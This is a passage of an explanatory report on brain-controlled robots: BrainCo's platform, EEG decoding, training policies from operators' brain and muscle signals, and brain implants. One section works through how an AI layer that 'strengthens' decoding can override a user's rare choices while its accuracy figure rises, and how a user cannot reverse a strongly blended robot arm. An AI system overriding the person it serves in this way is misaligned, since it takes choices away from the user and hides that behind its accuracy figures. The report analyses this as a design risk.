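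The EEG contributed less to this success than the name "brain-robot interface" suggests. The decoder chose correctly between the two actions 70 per cent of the time on the calibration recordings and 86 per cent in live use, but the live figure includes corrections by gaze. After each decision, the chosen command stays on display for five seconds, and looking away during that time switches it to the other one. Because there are only two actions and the switch is dependable, a user could get the right one even if the decoder guessed at random. The team acknowledges that eye tracking alone could have handled every input, but argues that dividing the work between eyes and imagination makes it less tiring.

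The study is therefore better evidence for the robot policy than for the BCI. A single policy, trained on an hour and a half of demonstrations, performed eight different actions with almost no failures. Users rated the system's usability 77 out of 100 and gave their lowest scores when asked about using it without help.

### Brain signals and learned policies

Liu and colleagues built EEG-Graspbot, an arm that moves fruit without relying on flicker or gaze. The user pictures an apple, a banana or an orange for 15 seconds, then imagines moving the left or right hand for another 15 to choose where the fruit should go. The decoders output two labels, and a conventional camera-based program grasps the fruit, so the brain signal itself never enters a learned policy.

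Four healthy students tried the system live. The decoder identified the fruit 40 per cent of the time and the imagined hand 63 per cent of the time, compared with 33 and 50 per cent for guessing. The arm's grasps succeeded 76 per cent of the time, with bananas the hardest at 56 per cent. The whole task succeeded in 21 per cent of attempts and took 107 seconds. With the same arm and random guesses in place of the EEG, about 13 per cent of attempts would have succeeded (⅓ × ½ × 0.76). The 21 per cent figure is probably slightly too high, because the team excluded some decoder settings that kept confusing one fruit with another.

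Graspbot had no step for rejecting a wrong label, and adding one would help more than a better arm. If users could reject every mistake, as in NOIR, choosing the fruit would take 2.5 tries on average, and choosing the hand 1.6. Making both choices would take about 97 seconds instead of 47, but roughly three quarters of attempts would succeed, since only the grasp could still fail.

The experiments divide their time very differently between the person and the robot:

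| System | Total time | Choosing, decoding and confirming | Robot's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOIR, average task | 20.3 min | 80% | 20% |
| NOIR 2.0, without proposals | 8.3 min | 58% | 42% |
| Smartphone system (Wang and colleagues), one grasp | 40 s | 38% | 62% |
| Gaze and EEG (Zhang, Dossa and colleagues), drinking task | 112 s | 65% | 35% |
| EEG-Graspbot, one fruit | 107 s | 49% | 51% |

*NI-ACT* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) goes further than Graspbot by feeding brain activity directly into a learned policy. The signals come from existing recordings of electrodes implanted in monkeys' brains, and the arm is simulated. An encoder turns about a second of activity from the motor areas into 128 numbers. The policy receives these numbers once, at the start, and then uses camera images to steer the arm until it has lifted one of three coloured cubes.

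Nothing in the scene indicates which cube to take, so the team could test whether the brain signal made the choice. With the correct recording, the arm went to the intended cube in all 30 test scenes and lifted it in 27. When the team substituted a recording for a different direction, the arm never lifted the original cube. In 16 of these scenes, the new recording corresponded to another cube. The arm lifted that cube in 13 of them and lifted nothing in the other three. A similar swap would answer the question about UCLA's copilot.

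Across 132 scenes, the arm lifted the intended cube 81 per cent of the time with the 128 numbers and 69 per cent with a plain label such as "direction 3". The gain seems to come from the form in which the network receives the choice, rather than from extra detail in the numbers. The policy did just as well when the team replaced each recording's numbers with the average for its direction, which contains no more information than the label. Moving the plain label to a different input of the network lowered success from 69 to 54 per cent.

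A headset decoder that outputs only "cup" might get the same benefit by looking up a stored pattern for "cup" and passing it to the policy. But the choice has to be right, and implants are far ahead of headsets at this. The encoder identified the correct direction out of seven 91 per cent of the time, which is 2.1 bits per choice, while Graspbot's fruit decoder conveyed 0.015 bits.

### How BrainCo's description fits

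In The Robot Report, Nyx He, a BrainCo senior vice president, credits a decade of research with "the ability to decode what a person intends to do". The decoders in the live experiments above either picked from a short menu or estimated a direction of movement. BrainCo's arm probably relied on a menu too.

紫牛新闻 reports that in BrainCo's scheme, AI strengthens the decoding and breaks the task into steps, which the robot carries out. To "grasp the cup," the robot could follow a list of positions that an engineer wrote in advance, like the four points in the smartphone system. A vision-language model could also plan a longer task, as in NOIR 2.0, or a learned policy could control the robot without separate steps. A booth demonstration with two objects would need only the engineer's list.

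Visitors could have moved the cup a hand's width to the side before the grasp to help tell whether the arm was replaying a fixed path or using a camera. An arm replaying a fixed path would miss the cup, while one using a camera would find it. Moving the cup while the arm was already on its way would have been a harder test, because a system that takes one picture and then moves without looking again would also miss.

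BrainCo connects the platform to other makers' robots, which probably supply much of the skill themselves. If the platform sends "grasp the cup" to an arm with a good grasping policy, the result will look impressive. An arm without one can't carry out the command until somebody writes or trains the missing skill. A laboratory that buys the platform should therefore not expect the grasp from the booth to work on its own robot after ten minutes, unless BrainCo also supplies the grasping skill.

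### When the robot pursues the wrong goal

With shared autonomy, a wrong decision starts a complete, well-executed movement towards the wrong object, whereas with manual steering it moves the robot only a few centimetres off course. NI-ACT's policy, for example, follows its first instruction until the end and corrects the arm's path to the wrong cube just as it would to the right one. In the system with gaze and EEG, a wrong action would take up to 20 seconds, and a new selection would take roughly another half-minute.

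Even with blending, the user may be unable to stop or reverse the arm. Suppose γ is 0.75 and the robot is moving the arm towards the apple at 10 centimetres a second, while the user, who wants the cup, commands it to move back at the same speed. The arm still moves towards the apple at 5 centimetres a second. If both commands are equally strong, the user can reverse the arm only when γ is below 0.5. This is a practical reason to reduce the robot's help as soon as the user's commands stop fitting the presumed goal.

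AI that "strengthens" the decoding can take away choices in a way that accuracy figures hide. Imagine a user who wants the cup nine times out of ten and the apple once, with a decoder that is right 80 per cent of the time. An AI layer that has learned this habit will combine it with the EEG. When the decoder outputs "apple", the probability that the user really wants the apple is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 31%

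so the AI layer picks the cup. It picks the cup every time, in fact, and is right 90 per cent of the time instead of 80. By that measure the system has improved, but the user can no longer get an apple, and the headset might as well be unplugged. NOIR 2.0 reduces this danger by letting the user reject a proposal. Developers could also report accuracy separately for the rarer choices.

A confirmation step reduces errors even if it relies on the same unreliable signal. If the decoder picks the right object 80 per cent of the time and also reads the user's yes or no correctly 80 per cent of the time, the system accepts a right choice in 64 per cent of rounds, accepts a wrong one in 4 per cent and starts again in the rest. About 94 per cent of the choices it acts on are then right, but the user has to make about 2.9 selections on average, counting confirmations, instead of one.

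The systems differ in what happens if the user does nothing. In the smartphone system, the arm stays still until the user imagines the lifting movement, so a missed signal only causes a delay. In the system with gaze and EEG, the command goes ahead after five seconds unless the user looks away. That is quicker when the decoder is usually right, but a user who is distracted or has misread the display will set the arm moving. Looking away late triggers the opposite action instead of cancelling the command, even if the user wanted neither.

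Jaw and eye signals make good vetoes because they are much clearer than EEG, but some of the people who most need a robot arm have lost control of their jaw, their eyes, or both. Researchers are also studying whether the error-related potential, the brain's response to noticing a mistake, could serve as a veto.

Stopping an arm that is already moving is more urgent than rejecting a choice. NOIR detects a clenched jaw from half a second of signal, during which an arm moving at 25 centimetres a second travels about 12 centimetres. Jaw clenching works far better than the imagined stop commands in the motorised arm frame, which failed about a third of the time. Zhang, Dossa and colleagues describe no command for halting the arm midway. Their software limits the arm's movement so that it can't get too close to the user, and resets it after 40 seconds if the task is unfinished, because the system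 can't detect that the policy has failed.

BrainCo's launch announcements mention neither a confirmation step nor a stop command. At a trade fair, a staff member can stand next to the arm with a hand on the switch. A user alone at home would need a stop signal that works every time, and the robot would need to respond to it safely. For example, an arm pouring hot tea should tip the pot back before it stops.

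## Using operators' brain signals to train robots

A robot arm given the command "grasp the cup" still needs the skill to do it, and robots increasingly learn such skills from recorded examples. BrainCo's other launch in Shanghai, the Embodied AI Data Collection Solution, is a set of equipment for recording these examples.

The most precise examples come from a wheeled robot with two arms. According to Gasgoo, the system records video from cameras on the robot's head and hands, the robot's movements, contact with its palms, and speech. One hand it can use is the Revo 3, which has 21 joints. China Daily's *BrainCo just released the Revo 3 dexterous hand* (2026) describes the joints as backdrivable, meaning pushing a finger turns its motor, which helps the controller respond to contact. Fingertip sensors detect when an object dents their surface by about 130 micrometres, slightly more than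 the thickness of a sheet of paper.

The RevoHuman glove collects examples without a robot. The wearer does the task by hand while the glove measures 21 joint angles to within 0.1 degrees and touch at 211 points. 紫牛新闻 reports that it also records the view from the wrist. The glove weighs 125 grams and takes nine seconds to put on. The cheapest material is simulated examples and first-person video from a headband called RevoEgo.

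BrainCo claims in its English release that the system also captures the operator's EEG and so records what the brain "is telling those hands to do". Neither Gasgoo's list of recorded signals nor 紫牛新闻's account of the launch includes EEG. BrainCo has not said which headset the operators wear, whether people using the glove wear one too, or whether a robot has learned anything from the recordings.

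The claim about the hands is also too strong. In experiments at Carnegie Mellon, a decoder choosing among three imagined finger movements was right about 60 per cent of the time. The glove measures every finger joint directly, so EEG would have to be useful for something other than hand movement.

### From demonstrations to a policy

The simplest way to train a policy network is behaviour cloning. The network receives what the robot's sensors recorded at one moment and predicts what the demonstrator did next. Training adjusts the network to make the average error as small as possible:

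L_action = (1/N) Σ ‖π(o_t) − a_t‖²

Here o_t is the sensor record at moment t, a_t is the demonstrator's action, π(o_t) is the network's prediction and N is the number of moments. If the demonstrator moved the gripper 2 centimetres to the left and the network predicted 3, training nudges the prediction towards 2. Newer policies use more elaborate versions of this error but learn from the same pairs of observations and actions.

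A small error can take the arm to a position that was not in the demonstrations, where the next prediction is likely to be worse. Developers therefore need examples with many starting positions, objects and recoveries from near misses. Data from a real robot contain actions that the robot can repeat exactly. Software first has to convert glove data from human hand movements into robot hand movements, which should be easier when both hands have 21 measured joints. Ordinary video does not show forces or joint angles, and the hand often blocks the camera's view of its fingers.

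Language models could learn from text already on the internet, but nobody had a reason to record millions of hours of joint angles. Gasgoo says the world had 500,000 hours of high-quality data for embodied AI in early 2026, and that a general model needs more than 10 million. It calls this a gap of over 99 per cent, but its figures give about 95 per cent, and it does not give a source for them.

Well-known research collections are far smaller. *Robo-EMG* (Pani, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists DROID at 76,000 demonstrations and 350 hours, or about 17 seconds each. Open X-Embodiment, which pools data from many types of robot, has more than a million demonstrations.

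Operating real robots remotely is expensive. A start-up promoting an alternative says on its undated launch page on Y Combinator's website that the hardware costs more than $40,000 per robot. If each robot recorded 2,000 hours a year, producing the missing 9.5 million hours in a year would take 4,750 robots. At $40,000 each, they would cost $190 million, excluding operators' pay.

Nobody really knows how much data would be enough. Encord, a US company that produces robot training data, estimates that it would take about five times all the video on YouTube (钟, 2026, *脑电波会成为物理AI的下一个突破口吗？*). YouTube users upload roughly 260 million hours a year, so Encord's estimate is more than a hundred times Gasgoo's.

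Encord's head of robot learning, Vineeth Velmurugan, also estimates that densely labelled recordings are worth 100 times as much as poor first-person video for training a specific task, and cost 20 times as much. If that is right, each dollar spent on them buys five times the value. The estimate comes from a seller, but it explains the interest in adding more signals to each hour of recording. Encord is trying EEG as one of them.

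### What the hands and cameras miss

A finished robot works without an operator, so it has no EEG to read, but developers can still use an operator's EEG during training. They can train the network to predict the EEG as an additional task, use the EEG to give some moments more weight, or turn it into a reward. Each use requires the EEG to contain information about the task that the other sensors do not capture.

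Encord is testing a headset from Zander Labs, a German company that makes EEG equipment. In a warehouse in California, an operator wears it while pulling blocks from a wobbly tower, according to InternetUA's *Мозкові хвилі стали наступним кроком до фізичного ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. Zander Labs says in a press release that its technology detects workload, focus, intent and recognition of errors.

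**Intention** seems the most natural candidate, because the brain prepares a movement before the hand starts. The monkey recordings that Li and colleagues used for their simulated arm show that this preparation can contain the movement's goal. In one task, signals recorded before the animal was allowed to move were enough to direct complete grasps. In another, a maze task, the hand often had to set off in a different direction from the target. Signals from the premotor cortex, which helps plan movements, led to a completed grasp 77 per cent of the time in the maze task, compared with 53 per cent for signals from the neighbouring primary motor cortex.

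Those signals came from implants. A scalp electrode picks up a mixture of signals from both areas, and the decoder in Crell and colleagues' experiment detected fewer than a third of the movements that people chose to make. Even a perfect detector would have limited value in a finished recording, since the software can check later in the recording where the hand went. EEG would add more information when the operator changed their mind before moving or hesitated between two objects.

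**Workload and attention** could show which parts of a task are difficult. If an operator carries a cup across the table easily but concentrates hard while fitting its lid, training could count errors in fitting the lid three times as heavily. Lucas Gehrke, a neuroscientist at Zander Labs, suggests that brain activity could also help developers decide when a robot should switch to its most powerful model. But what is hard for the operator may not be hard for the robot. Someone controlling an arm from a distance may struggle with the lid mainly because the camera angle is awkward. The glove also already records slow, careful hand movements, which are a fairly good sign of difficulty.

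**Recognising mistakes** from brain signals looks more promising. Behaviour cloning copies a demonstrator's slips unless somebody marks them. Many slips are obvious from the recording because the object falls or the hand goes back. Others are a matter of judgement, such as an arm passing uncomfortably close to a full glass without touching it. Gloves and cameras don't measure that discomfort, but it may show up in the brain signals of someone watching.

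### Error-related potentials

When people notice a mistake, whether their own or a robot's, the EEG over the middle of the head typically dips and then rises within about half a second, a response called the error-related potential. It appears without effort, so the person doesn't have to press a button or interrupt the task. But the response is only a few microvolts, and a decoder has to detect it after a single event because the robot can't repeat the mistake many times to produce an average.

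The most direct use of these signals is to correct a robot as it works. DelPreto and colleagues at MIT did this in one of the studies that Kim (2025) draws on in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, a master's thesis at Korea University. A person watched a robot reach for one of several targets. If the person's EEG showed an error-related potential, the robot stopped, and the person pointed it to the right target with a hand gesture that electrodes on the forearm detected. The robot's share of correct choices rose from about 70 per cent to more than 97 per cent.

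Kim used the response as a reward instead. In reinforcement learning, a robot tries many actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. If it is rewarded only for finishing the task, it may make thousands of attempts without learning anything. Engineers usually add intermediate rewards by hand, such as one for staying close to a good path, but they have to design new ones for each task.

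The robot, a simulated arm, had to carry a can past four obstacles. An EEGNet decoder used an observer's EEG to estimate the probability p that they had noticed an error, and the arm received a reward of 1 − p. The decoder was right 70 to 90 per cent of the time for most of the 12 observers. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39 per cent of attempts with the EEG reward, 54 per cent with hand-designed rewards and none with only the basic rewards for success and penalties for collisions.

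Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, trained a similar arm for longer and varied the influence of the EEG:

r_total = r_task + α(0.5 − p)

When α is 0.3, an action that the decoder rates as 80 per cent likely to be a mistake lowers the arm's reward by 0.09 points. The other term, r_task, contains the rewards for success and penalties for collisions.

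| Weight of the EEG reward (α) | Successful attempts | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no EEG) | 22% | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.7 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.4 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.9 |

A moderate weight improved results, but a large one worsened them, probably because the arm became too cautious to finish. The success rates had standard deviations of 32 to 45 percentage points, so the exact ranking of the weights means little. In the thesis, a weight of 0.7 gave the best results, but it used a different reward formula. The arm also learned something without EEG when it had more time, which suggests that the main benefit of EEG is faster learning.

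A more serious problem is that nobody watched the simulated arm. During training, the software replayed EEG from an older public dataset in which 12 people had watched a real robot. Neither study makes clear how the software matched recordings to movements. If it replayed an "error" recording whenever the simulated arm made a mistake, the simulator must already have been able to detect mistakes, and the engineers could have used that information to train the arm directly. The experiments would then show that a robot can learn from noisy feedback, which is a useful result, but not that a person's brain signals can teach it anything the engineers had not already programmed.

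A live test looks feasible because each policy in the thesis was trained for 150 attempts, which a person could watch in a day or two. The test would also show whether observers keep responding after dozens of mistakes or stop paying attention.

### Noisy labels

Because operators' mistakes are rare, a decoder with 80 per cent accuracy would mostly flag good movements when labelling recordings. Suppose an operator makes 1,000 movements, 50 of them mistakes, and the decoder is right 80 per cent of the time for both good movements and mistakes. It would find 40 of the mistakes but also flag 190 good movements, so only about one flag in six would be correct. Deleting every flagged movement would discard a fifth of the good data. A person could review the flagged clips instead, which would be quicker than watching everything, but the ten missed mistakes would remain in the data.

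The decoder also needs a known moment at which to check the brain signals. In the dataset that the Korean studies used, every recording was aligned with the moment when the observer saw the robot's response. There is no such moment when someone is folding a shirt with two robot arms, and their doubts may build up over several seconds. A decoder that checks continuously produces many false alarms, as does one that has to recognise the idle state.

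Operators also move much more than the volunteers in most EEG experiments. They turn their heads, reach and tense their necks, and signals from those muscles contaminate the recording. A headset therefore works best on someone sitting still, unlike a glove, which works better the more the hand does.

Recording EEG also adds time and expense. Even a dry headset can take 15 minutes to fit, as in the Roche comparison, so an operator without one could record for 14 per cent longer in a two-hour session. EEG has to improve the policy by more than those extra demonstrations would, and by enough to justify buying the equipment and obtaining consent for brain recordings. A company that wants thousands of people to record housework in their own homes will find it much easier to send each of them a camera.

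### What happened with muscle signals

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained the same policy on demonstrations with and without the operator's EEG. The closest comparison, by Pani and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong, used muscle signals (EMG). Ten operators wore eight EMG sensors on the hand, forearm and upper arm while controlling a robot arm by moving a second arm linked to it. They recorded 4,500 demonstrations of 15 tasks on the real robot.

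The team trained the π0.5 policy to do two things at once, predict the operator's next actions and predict a summary of the operator's muscle activity:

L_total = L_action + λL_EMG

The weight λ determines how much the second exercise counts. After training, the team removed the part of the network that predicts muscle activity, so the robot worked from its usual inputs and nobody had to wear sensors.

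Across nine real-world tasks with 50 attempts each, average success rose from 40.9 to 58.9 per cent. Success at placing a syringe on a hand improved most, from 46 to 88 per cent, while success at moving a tennis ball between containers rose only from 16 to 20 per cent. When the team covered one of the cameras, success fell by 10 percentage points instead of 25, though this test had only 10 attempts per task.

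The gain depended heavily on how the team used the signal. On five of the tasks, the average was 68 per cent with λ at 0.1 but 48 per cent with λ at 0.01, which was no better than without EMG. Replacing the learned summary of muscle activity with a simple average for each sensor gave only about a third of the improvement. The best results usually came from linking each action to the previous 1.5 seconds of muscle activity.

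Pani and colleagues have shown that a signal from the operator's body can improve a policy even though the robot never receives that signal in use. That makes BrainCo's idea more plausible. But muscles act directly on the controls, and their signals reflect effort that a camera can't see. EEG signals are weaker and further removed from the action. Contaminated EEG may also help because it contains muscle activity, in which case a few sensors on the arm would work better. Encord is also collecting muscle signals, and in October 2026 it released EMG-1, which it calls the largest open dataset linking muscle signals to robotic AI.

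### A fair test of EEG

An experiment could settle the question by recording one set of demonstrations with everything attached: cameras, glove or robot, EEG, muscle sensors and an eye tracker. The team would then train the same network several times, changing only the extra signal:

| Training data | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| Actions and video only | The level that EEG has to beat |
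| The same, plus EEG | Whether EEG is associated with a gain |
| The same, plus EEG from a different demonstration | Whether any extra exercise would have helped as much |
| The same, plus muscle and eye signals | Whether cheaper sensors give the same gain |
| The same, plus muscle, eye and EEG signals | Whether EEG adds anything to them |
| More demonstrations for the same money, no EEG | Whether EEG is worth its cost |

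The team should choose settings such as λ on separate tasks, repeat each training run several times, and have someone who doesn't know which policy is running judge the robot's attempts. About 120 attempts per policy would usually be enough to detect a gain as large as the one from muscle signals, but detecting a rise from 50 to 55 per cent would take nearly 1,600.

Encord plans a simpler version, which it describes as a trial with Zander Labs. It will record a first EEG dataset, test it on customers' robot models and expand only if performance improves. Zander Labs already claims on its website that adding these brain responses to training produces models that make better decisions and finish tasks faster. BrainCo could itself compare models trained with and without the responses, since it makes the headset, the glove and the robot hand.

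## Other headset systems and brain implants

BrainCo advertises its platform as the "world's first integrated" one for controlling robots with brain signals. Researchers had been steering robots with EEG for well over a decade before the launch, so the claim depends on the word "integrated". The Chinese headline at IT之家 uses 全球首发, which normally means only that a product is making its worldwide debut.

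The nearest earlier product is probably g.BCIsys, a research system from g.tec, the Austrian company whose equipment BrainCo used as the benchmark for one of its headbands. It includes an amplifier, decoding software and "ready to go" paradigms for spelling, cursor control and robot control. Besides motor imagery, SSVEP and the P300, it supports targets that each flicker in their own irregular pattern, which g.tec considers promising for continuous control of a robot. If the wearer looks at none of the flickering lights, the robot stays still. BrainCo has not announced an equivalent function. In 2009, two g.tec researchers, Robert Prückl and Christoph Guger, published a paper on steering a small robot with flickering lights.

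The Austrian system requires more work from its users, however. It runs in Simulink, an engineering program for building systems by connecting blocks, and g.tec promises an experiment within a few hours, while BrainCo promises control in ten minutes. g.tec also advertises no ready-made connections to other companies' humanoids or robot dogs, so a laboratory may have to program them itself.

Free software offers many of the same functions. BCI2000, which began at the Wadsworth Center in New York State, has offered recording, decoding and standard paradigms since the early 2000s. OpenViBE, from the French research institute Inria, lets users assemble an experiment by joining boxes on a screen and comes with examples for motor imagery, SSVEP and the P300. ROS-Neuro, which Luca Tonin and colleagues at the University of Padua described in 2022, is the closest to BrainCo's idea. It connects EEG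 decoding to the Robot Operating System, a set of programs that many manufacturers' robots already support. A laboratory that uses free software still has to buy a headset, install the software and fix any compatibility problems itself.

BrainCo supplies the headset, a graphical decoding program and links to several makes of robot as one product. This may well be the first such package sold, although that is hard to prove, and BrainCo has published no comparison with rival products. The package uses the same methods as other systems, but it could save weeks of work for a robotics company without an EEG specialist.

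### Other Chinese headset demonstrations

In a video from the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, the centre's humanoid TienKung 3.0 turns the pages of a book for an operator wearing a headset. The centre unveiled the robot in February 2026, five months before BrainCo's launch. RoboHorizon's *Mind-Controlled Humanoid Robot Turns Pages, No Brain Surgery Required* presents the video as a step towards assistants for people with paralysis, but gives no figures for accuracy, speed or number of commands.

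Turning a page takes only one command, so the system cannot confuse it with another. The difficulty is avoiding false commands when the reader is not trying to turn the page, since a single one in the middle of a page loses the reader's place. A video of successful turns does not show how often that happens. Lifting one thin sheet without the next is also difficult, but that depends on the robot's fingers, not the headset.

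The results for Xi'an Jiaotong University's robot dog are much better documented, at least by the standards of these demonstrations. The dog responds to 11 commands with more than 95 per cent accuracy and a lag of about one second, according to the university's *From mind to machine*. Each command conveys 3.0 bits by the information transfer rate formula, compared with 0.66 for the dry headset with three flickering targets that Pan and colleagues tested.

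The university describes the commands as intentions such as "move forward", but does not explain what the wearer does to make them detectable in the EEG. The wearer is unlikely to be imagining movements, because NOIR's decoder was right only 42 per cent of the time with four imagined movements, and 95 per cent with 11 would be extraordinary. A display with 11 visual targets could plausibly reach that accuracy, and project leader Xu Guanghua's group has worked for years on displays whose patterns move back and forth as a gentler alternative to flicker. If the dog is controlled through such a display, the wearer has to look at the targets instead of at the dog, unless the software overlays them on video from the dog's camera.

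Xu says the user decides only where to go, while the dog plans the path and avoids obstacles. This shared autonomy is necessary because of the one-second lag, during which a dog walking at one metre a second covers a metre before it responds to "turn". But several of the 11 commands, such as forward, backward and turning, steer the dog rather than give it a destination. The system may have separate modes for steering and navigation, or the 95 per cent figure may come from steering while navigation is a separate function.

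Pandaily's *Brain-Computer Interface Steals Spotlight at 2025 World Robot Championship in Beijing* (2025) reports that the team exhibited the dog in August 2025 at a robot contest in Beijing, where more than 200 teams entered the BCI competition. Tsinghua University showed a drone that an operator steered around obstacles with brain signals. Exhibits from the 2026 contest appeared at that August's World Robot Conference, including a wheelchair from Yanshan University with a robot arm and hand. A person wearing a helmet can steer the chair and have the arm pick things up without speaking or moving a finger, according to CRI's *Über Gehirnsignale gesteuerte Roboter erkunden „Gedankenkontrolle“ auf der World Robot Conference* (2026). The Yanshan team intends it for patients who want to look after themselves again.

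The wheelchair combines driving with control of a robotic arm, two tasks that most demonstrations keep separate. To get a bottle from a shelf, the user has to drive to it, switch from the chair to the arm and then choose the bottle. A driving mistake moves the user as well as the chair. CRI gives no figures for any of these steps and does not say whether a patient has tried the chair.

Some wheelchairs described as BCI-powered hardly depend on brain signals. Newsgd's *Tech for accessibility* applies that term to a wheelchair from the Guangzhou company IHNNK. Its headband records brain signals, eye movements and head movements, but users drive, turn and stop by tilting their heads.

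### What implants gain

The skull weakens and blurs brain signals before they reach a headset. An electrode inside the skull avoids this problem and picks up less interference from the jaw and eyes. According to g.tec, electrodes on the brain's surface can record activity between about 70 and 200 hertz, which scalp EEG cannot detect and which changes with movement in a smaller area than the mu rhythm does.

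Manufacturers place the electrodes at different depths. The EEG manufacturer Neuracle puts them outside the dura, the tough membrane between the skull and the brain. NeuroXess, a Shanghai company, places them under the dura, on the surface of the brain. Neuralink and the Chinese Academy of Sciences insert thin, flexible electrodes into the cortex, close enough to record the pulses of individual neurons. Deeper electrodes generally provide more detail, but they touch or penetrate brain tissue.

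Pulses from individual neurons make it possible to decode a direction instead of picking an option from a list. Many neurons in the motor cortex fire fastest for movement in one preferred direction and more slowly the further the movement departs from it. In a simple model, the firing rate is

f = b + k cos(θ − θ₀)

where b is the neuron's average rate, k is how strongly it responds, θ is the direction of the intended movement and θ₀ is the neuron's preferred direction. Take two neurons that both average 20 pulses a second with a k of 20, one preferring movement to the right and the other movement upwards. If they fire at 40 and 20 pulses a second, the person intends to move right. If both fire at 34, the direction is diagonally up and to the right. Real neurons are noisy, so a decoder combines dozens or hundreds, but it can update its estimate many times a second and add further dimensions,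 such as turning the wrist.

Laboratories used brain implants to control robot arms long before the current companies entered the field. *Reach and grasp by people with tetraplegia using a neurally controlled robotic arm* (2012) describes a woman who could not speak or use her limbs after a stroke. She steered a robot arm across a table to a bottle, triggered the grasp and drank coffee through a straw in four of six attempts. *High-performance neuroprosthetic control by an individual with tetraplegia* (2013) describes another woman, who controlled seven degrees of freedom at once: three for the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for the grip. She succeeded in about 92 per cent of reaching tests. Both women had connectors protruding from the scalp, with cables to equipment in the room. The companies' main advance is to make implants wireless and small enough to use at home.

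### Surgery and upkeep

Researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University say implants can cause injury, infection and immune rejection, and that their signal fades over time. The researchers make headsets, so they have a reason to stress these drawbacks, but neurosurgeons would recognise them too.

Recent operations seem to have gone smoothly. A hospital in London operated on the first British participant in Neuralink's trials, who controlled a computer within hours and went home the next day, according to NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant*. The Chinese Academy of Sciences inserts its implant through a 5-millimetre opening. China Daily's *China's BMI tech reaches new heights* (2025) reports that its first patient had no infection or electrode failure in roughly the first three months. All three of its 2025 patients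 were in good health that December. But three patients are far too few to establish that an operation is safe. An operation that caused a serious complication in one patient out of three would still have a 30 per cent chance of causing none in the first three.

Implanted electrodes can shift slightly, and scar tissue can grow around them, so the decoder needs regular adjustment. Nexithon Technologies' *NeuroXess Is Filing to Go Public* (2026) reports that Neuralink cut recalibration for some users from about ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week by first training its decoders on unlabelled recordings. Evidence on durability is also improving. Nature Asia's *Brain implant restores communication independence at home* (2026) reports that one person with severe paralysis used an implant for speech and computer control at home almost every day for nearly two years.

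字母榜's *脑机接口，让一些瘫痪患者站起来了* (2026) reports that Chinese provinces have set guide prices of about 6,000 to 6,600 yuan for placing an implant and 960 yuan for fitting a headset. These fees understate the full cost of an implant because they seem to cover the hospital's work but not the device, which Shanghai's health insurance lists separately. Removing an implant carries another fee. 经济观察报's *那些用上脑机接口的人们* (2026) reports a harder problem: nobody has settled who maintains an implant if its manufacturer goes bankrupt, whereas a headset user can simply stop wearing the device.

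Few patients qualify for an implant at present. Xuanwu Hospital in Beijing had 300 to 400 people with spinal cord injuries in its database and enrolled about ten after several rounds of screening. Wang Yihe, a neurosurgeon there, told 经济观察报 that many patients expect an implant to make them well again, which is "basically impossible", and that implants do not help everyone. Patients also need practice to use one. One of the hospital's patients, whose legs had been paralysed for years, trained with an implant, electrical stimulation of the spinal cord and a motorised frame. At first he had to imagine lifting his leg many times to take a single step, and he needed three months to manage three steps in a row.

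### The Chinese Academy of Sciences patients

Surgeons in Shanghai gave brain implants to two people with high-level paralysis, one in June and one in October 2025. Between them, they have steered a power wheelchair, sent a robot dog to fetch deliveries, and used a robot arm to grasp a cup and drink water, according to China Daily's *Breakthrough in BMI tech aids patients* (2025). The patient who received his implant in June learned to use a cursor and a tablet after two weeks of training, then asked the team for something he could use in the physical world. He compares driving the wheelchair to moving a character in a video game without thinking about the joystick.

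That comparison describes the advantage over a headset well. A driver has to make many small corrections while watching the path, which is hard to do with motor imagery or flickering targets. But China Daily gives no success rate for the wheelchair, dog or arm, so his description is the best evidence available of how well the system works.

China Daily puts the delay from recording the neural signal to the device carrying out the command at under 100 milliseconds. 环球网's *“物随心动”,意念操控智能轮椅* describes the delay as ending when the system sends the command, which is a more believable endpoint for a heavy wheelchair. It adds that the body's own pathway takes about 200 milliseconds. An implant decoder can work with a much shorter stretch of signal than a headset decoder, which limits the comparison with BrainCo's seemingly similar figure of under 200 milliseconds.

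The research team also said that its control of a power wheelchair and a robot dog by thought alone was a world first. That can only be true of implants, because Xi'an Jiaotong University had exhibited its headset-controlled robot dog four months earlier, and EEG wheelchairs are much older.

### NeuroXess and the meaning of 84 per cent

On 16 November 2026, NeuroXess released results from a test site where a man with high-level paralysis practises going out, shopping, managing a home and socialising. According to company figures reported in 界面新闻's *脑虎披露“三全”脑机接口最新进展，AI协同下连续出行任务一次性完成率达84%* (2026), the system issued commands less than 50 milliseconds after receiving neural signals and recognised nearly all of the man's intentions correctly when he switched between devices. With a motorised glove, he picked up small objects in more than 95 per cent of attempts. He completed 84 per cent of continuous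 tasks at the first attempt.

The meaning of the 84 per cent success rate depends heavily on what counts as one task. Nexithon Technologies takes it to cover a full trip, in which the man leaves a flat, passes a barrier, finds a shelf in a shop and pays. 界面新闻 gives leaving home, avoiding obstacles and moving ahead as examples of the tasks, without mentioning the shop. If the figure applies to a trip of ten steps, each step must succeed more than 98 per cent of the time. If it applies to each task, a trip of five tasks would succeed at the first attempt only 42 per cent of the time (0.84⁵).

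The number of attempts is also missing. If the man succeeded in 21 of 25 attempts, for example, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 94 per cent. He also worked with an AI system, so the wheelchair may have avoided some of the obstacles itself. Still, the test is closer to daily life than a grasp at a booth, because the man had to make several decisions in sequence and had no other way to move the chair.

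The company's first patient with this model was a 28-year-old man who had been injured eight years earlier. Pandaily reports that he controlled a computer on the fifth day after surgery and later reached 5.2 bits a second. 新民晚报 adds that he controlled a humanoid robot and used an air-driven glove to move each of his own fingers. Nexithon Technologies reports decoding accuracy of 96 per cent for him after more than six months and 91 per cent for a second patient after four, but it does not specify the task, so these percentages cannot be compared with a headset's. NeuroXess started a larger trial with 15 hospitals in July 2026, and regulators will want to see the results before they approve the implant.

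### Neuracle's approved implant

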